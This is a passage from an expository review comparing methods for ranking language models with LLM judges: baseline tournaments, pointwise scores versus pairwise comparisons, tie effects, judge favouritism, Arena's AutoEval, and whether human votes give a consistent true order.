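The gains were small for the strongest judges. With 19 models, swapping three or four pairs of neighbours in the ranking would account for the difference between 0.964 and 0.970, and with 250 prompts GPT-4o did slightly better with the baseline (0.963 versus 0.960). The tournament helped middling judges most and did not help the two weakest. The choice of baseline may also have favoured the tournament, since the baseline was the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the candidates were the top 19 models on Chatbot Arena.

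Knockout tournaments are less convenient for a leaderboard that grows. Son and colleagues tried placing a new model by a kind of binary search, but found this less reliable than using the top model's answers as a baseline for comparison.

### Pointwise scores

Pointwise scores can rank models as well as comparisons do if the judge is strong enough. Gao and colleagues gave each method the same number of judge calls and checked the resulting rankings against Chatbot Arena's. With strong judges, pointwise scores matched Chatbot Arena's ranking slightly better than win-or-lose comparisons did, but with weaker judges they did considerably worse.

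Five-grade comparisons also did worse than win-or-lose comparisons in almost every case. However, the grades were converted to wins and losses before the models were ranked, so the experiment tested whether extra grades help a judge pick the winner, not whether the size of a win is useful.

Remeli and Hardt found a similar difference between strong and weak judges on questions with known answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the judge gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions. When it marked each answer as correct or incorrect, its ranking of 11 models put 21 of the 55 model pairs in the wrong order. When it compared answers two at a time, its ranking put 11 of the model pairs in the wrong order. OpenAI's o3, which could answer 59.3% of the questions, ranked the models slightly better by marking answers separately. Comparisons also helped in two of the other three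 tests with weak judges. In the third, Gemma 3 27B's marks gave a better ranking because its mistakes happened to follow the models' true order.

Lin and colleagues found that, for WildBench's top models, the pairwise comparisons had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ratings, while the pointwise scores had a correlation of 0.95. With three baselines, the comparisons needed three times as many judge calls as the pointwise scores. The pointwise scores may be good enough for a developer who wants a quick check during training.

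Comparisons seem to have a larger advantage over separate scores when the judge assesses something less familiar than overall quality. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two judge models assess particular traits in six pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. The judges' results correlated at 0.71 when they compared each piece with a baseline reference answer, and at 0.36 when they scored each piece separately. At those correlations, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 1.6 calls per piece with comparisons and seven with separate scores. Separate scores for general quality were more reliable, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.78.

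A judge's marks can also conflict with its own comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues checked 10,800 pairs of answers, with each answer marked from 1 to 5, and found conflicts in 28.0% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 23.3% with Llama 3.1 70B. These include pairs where the judge gave both answers the same mark but preferred one in a direct comparison, so not all the conflicts were reversals. Using a 100-point scale and averaging over the judge's probabilities lowered the rates to 22.6% and 14.9%, so rounding caused only part of the conflict.

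Ties matter most when an evaluator needs the best answer to a particular prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* describes a judge whose coarse marks tied on 67% of pairs. Using those marks to choose between two answers achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice, while direct comparisons achieved 61%. Ties matter less on a leaderboard because it averages over hundreds of prompts, which lets small differences in marks add up.

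*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) compared average scores with win counts, using automatic measures such as accuracy and edit distance instead of judges. The averages gave more reliable rankings but underestimated strong models that made rare, serious errors. Some users, however, would want those errors to count heavily.

Arena's AutoEval combines a pointwise score with a ranking from comparisons. Arena trained a model on millions of human votes to give each answer a single score that tends to be higher for answers people prefer. To evaluate a new language model, AutoEval takes real prompts, scores the answers from the new model and its opponents, and converts the difference on each prompt into a probability of winning. It adds these probabilities, as artificial votes, to the human votes for other models and calculates ratings in the usual way.

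Arena trained a version of AutoEval on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. In a test with more than 40 models, it picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. If these points work like chess ratings, a 15-point lead means people prefer the stronger model only about 52% of the time. This is impressive for a pointwise method, but AutoEval was trained on the same kind of votes it had to predict. A general-purpose judge asked for a mark out of ten has no such training, so AutoEval's results are not evidence that ordinary pointwise scores are accurate.

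Gao and colleagues found that the judges that agreed best with people on individual pairs did not always produce the best rankings of models. One reason, given in *JuStRank*, a 2024 study by Gera and colleagues, is that a judge may favour particular models. Unlike random mistakes, this bias doesn't cancel out over many prompts.

### What counts as the true order

Most of these studies treat Chatbot Arena's human votes as the correct ranking. This is the right standard for predicting which model visitors to that site will prefer, but human votes can contain cycles too. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) analysed 244,978 votes on 57 models. They looked at sets of three models in which the first won most of its votes against the second, and the second won most of its votes against the third. A Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in only 77.3% of cases. Some of the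 failures are probably noise, since the average pair of models had only about 150 votes, and a statistical test found no significant inconsistency overall.

Vote totals for each pair can also hide disagreement between groups of voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of voters rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. In a second population, voters disagree about the other five models, but everyone puts f fourth. Both populations produce the same results for every pair, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks f last in both. Yet f is the favourite of 40% of voters in the first population and of nobody in the second. No method that uses only the totals for each pair can detect this difference, whether the totals come from comparisons with a baseline or from a round robin.

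A round robin by the same judge is the right standard for measuring how much a baseline distorts that judge's preferences, but it cannot show whether the judge is correct. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the round robin disagreed with the human ranking on about 58 of 231 pairs, while the ranking with o3 Mini as the baseline differed from the round robin on only 6. With a reasonable baseline, the judge's disagreement with people was therefore a much larger problem than the use of a baseline.

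A statistical model can also correct for a judge's favouritism. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends extending the Bradley-Terry model with a term for each judge's preference for particular models, alongside terms for order and length. Estimating those preferences requires several judges, because data from only one cannot separate a model's strength from the judge's liking for it.

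Task accuracy doesn't depend on taste because the questions have known answers. Remeli and Hardt (ICML 2026) converted five benchmarks into questions with free-form answers. Their judges compared answers from randomly chosen pairs of models without seeing the correct answers. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the resulting rankings put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the opposite order from the accuracy ranking on four benchmarks, and 20% on SimpleQA.

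The average Kendall correlation with accuracy was 0.80 for all pairs and still 0.68 for only the pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. Repetition after the final answer was one useful clue, because the models that did this tended to be less accurate. In an experiment with o3 as the judge, adding such repetition to one of two equally correct answers cut that answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect.

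The test was easier than many real comparisons because Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. It also used many opponents, so its results support direct comparisons more than they support a fixed baseline. Accuracy can check a ranking only on questions with an answer key, where evaluators have the least need for a judge. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether comparisons are as good at finding the better answer when the task is to write an essay or give advice.
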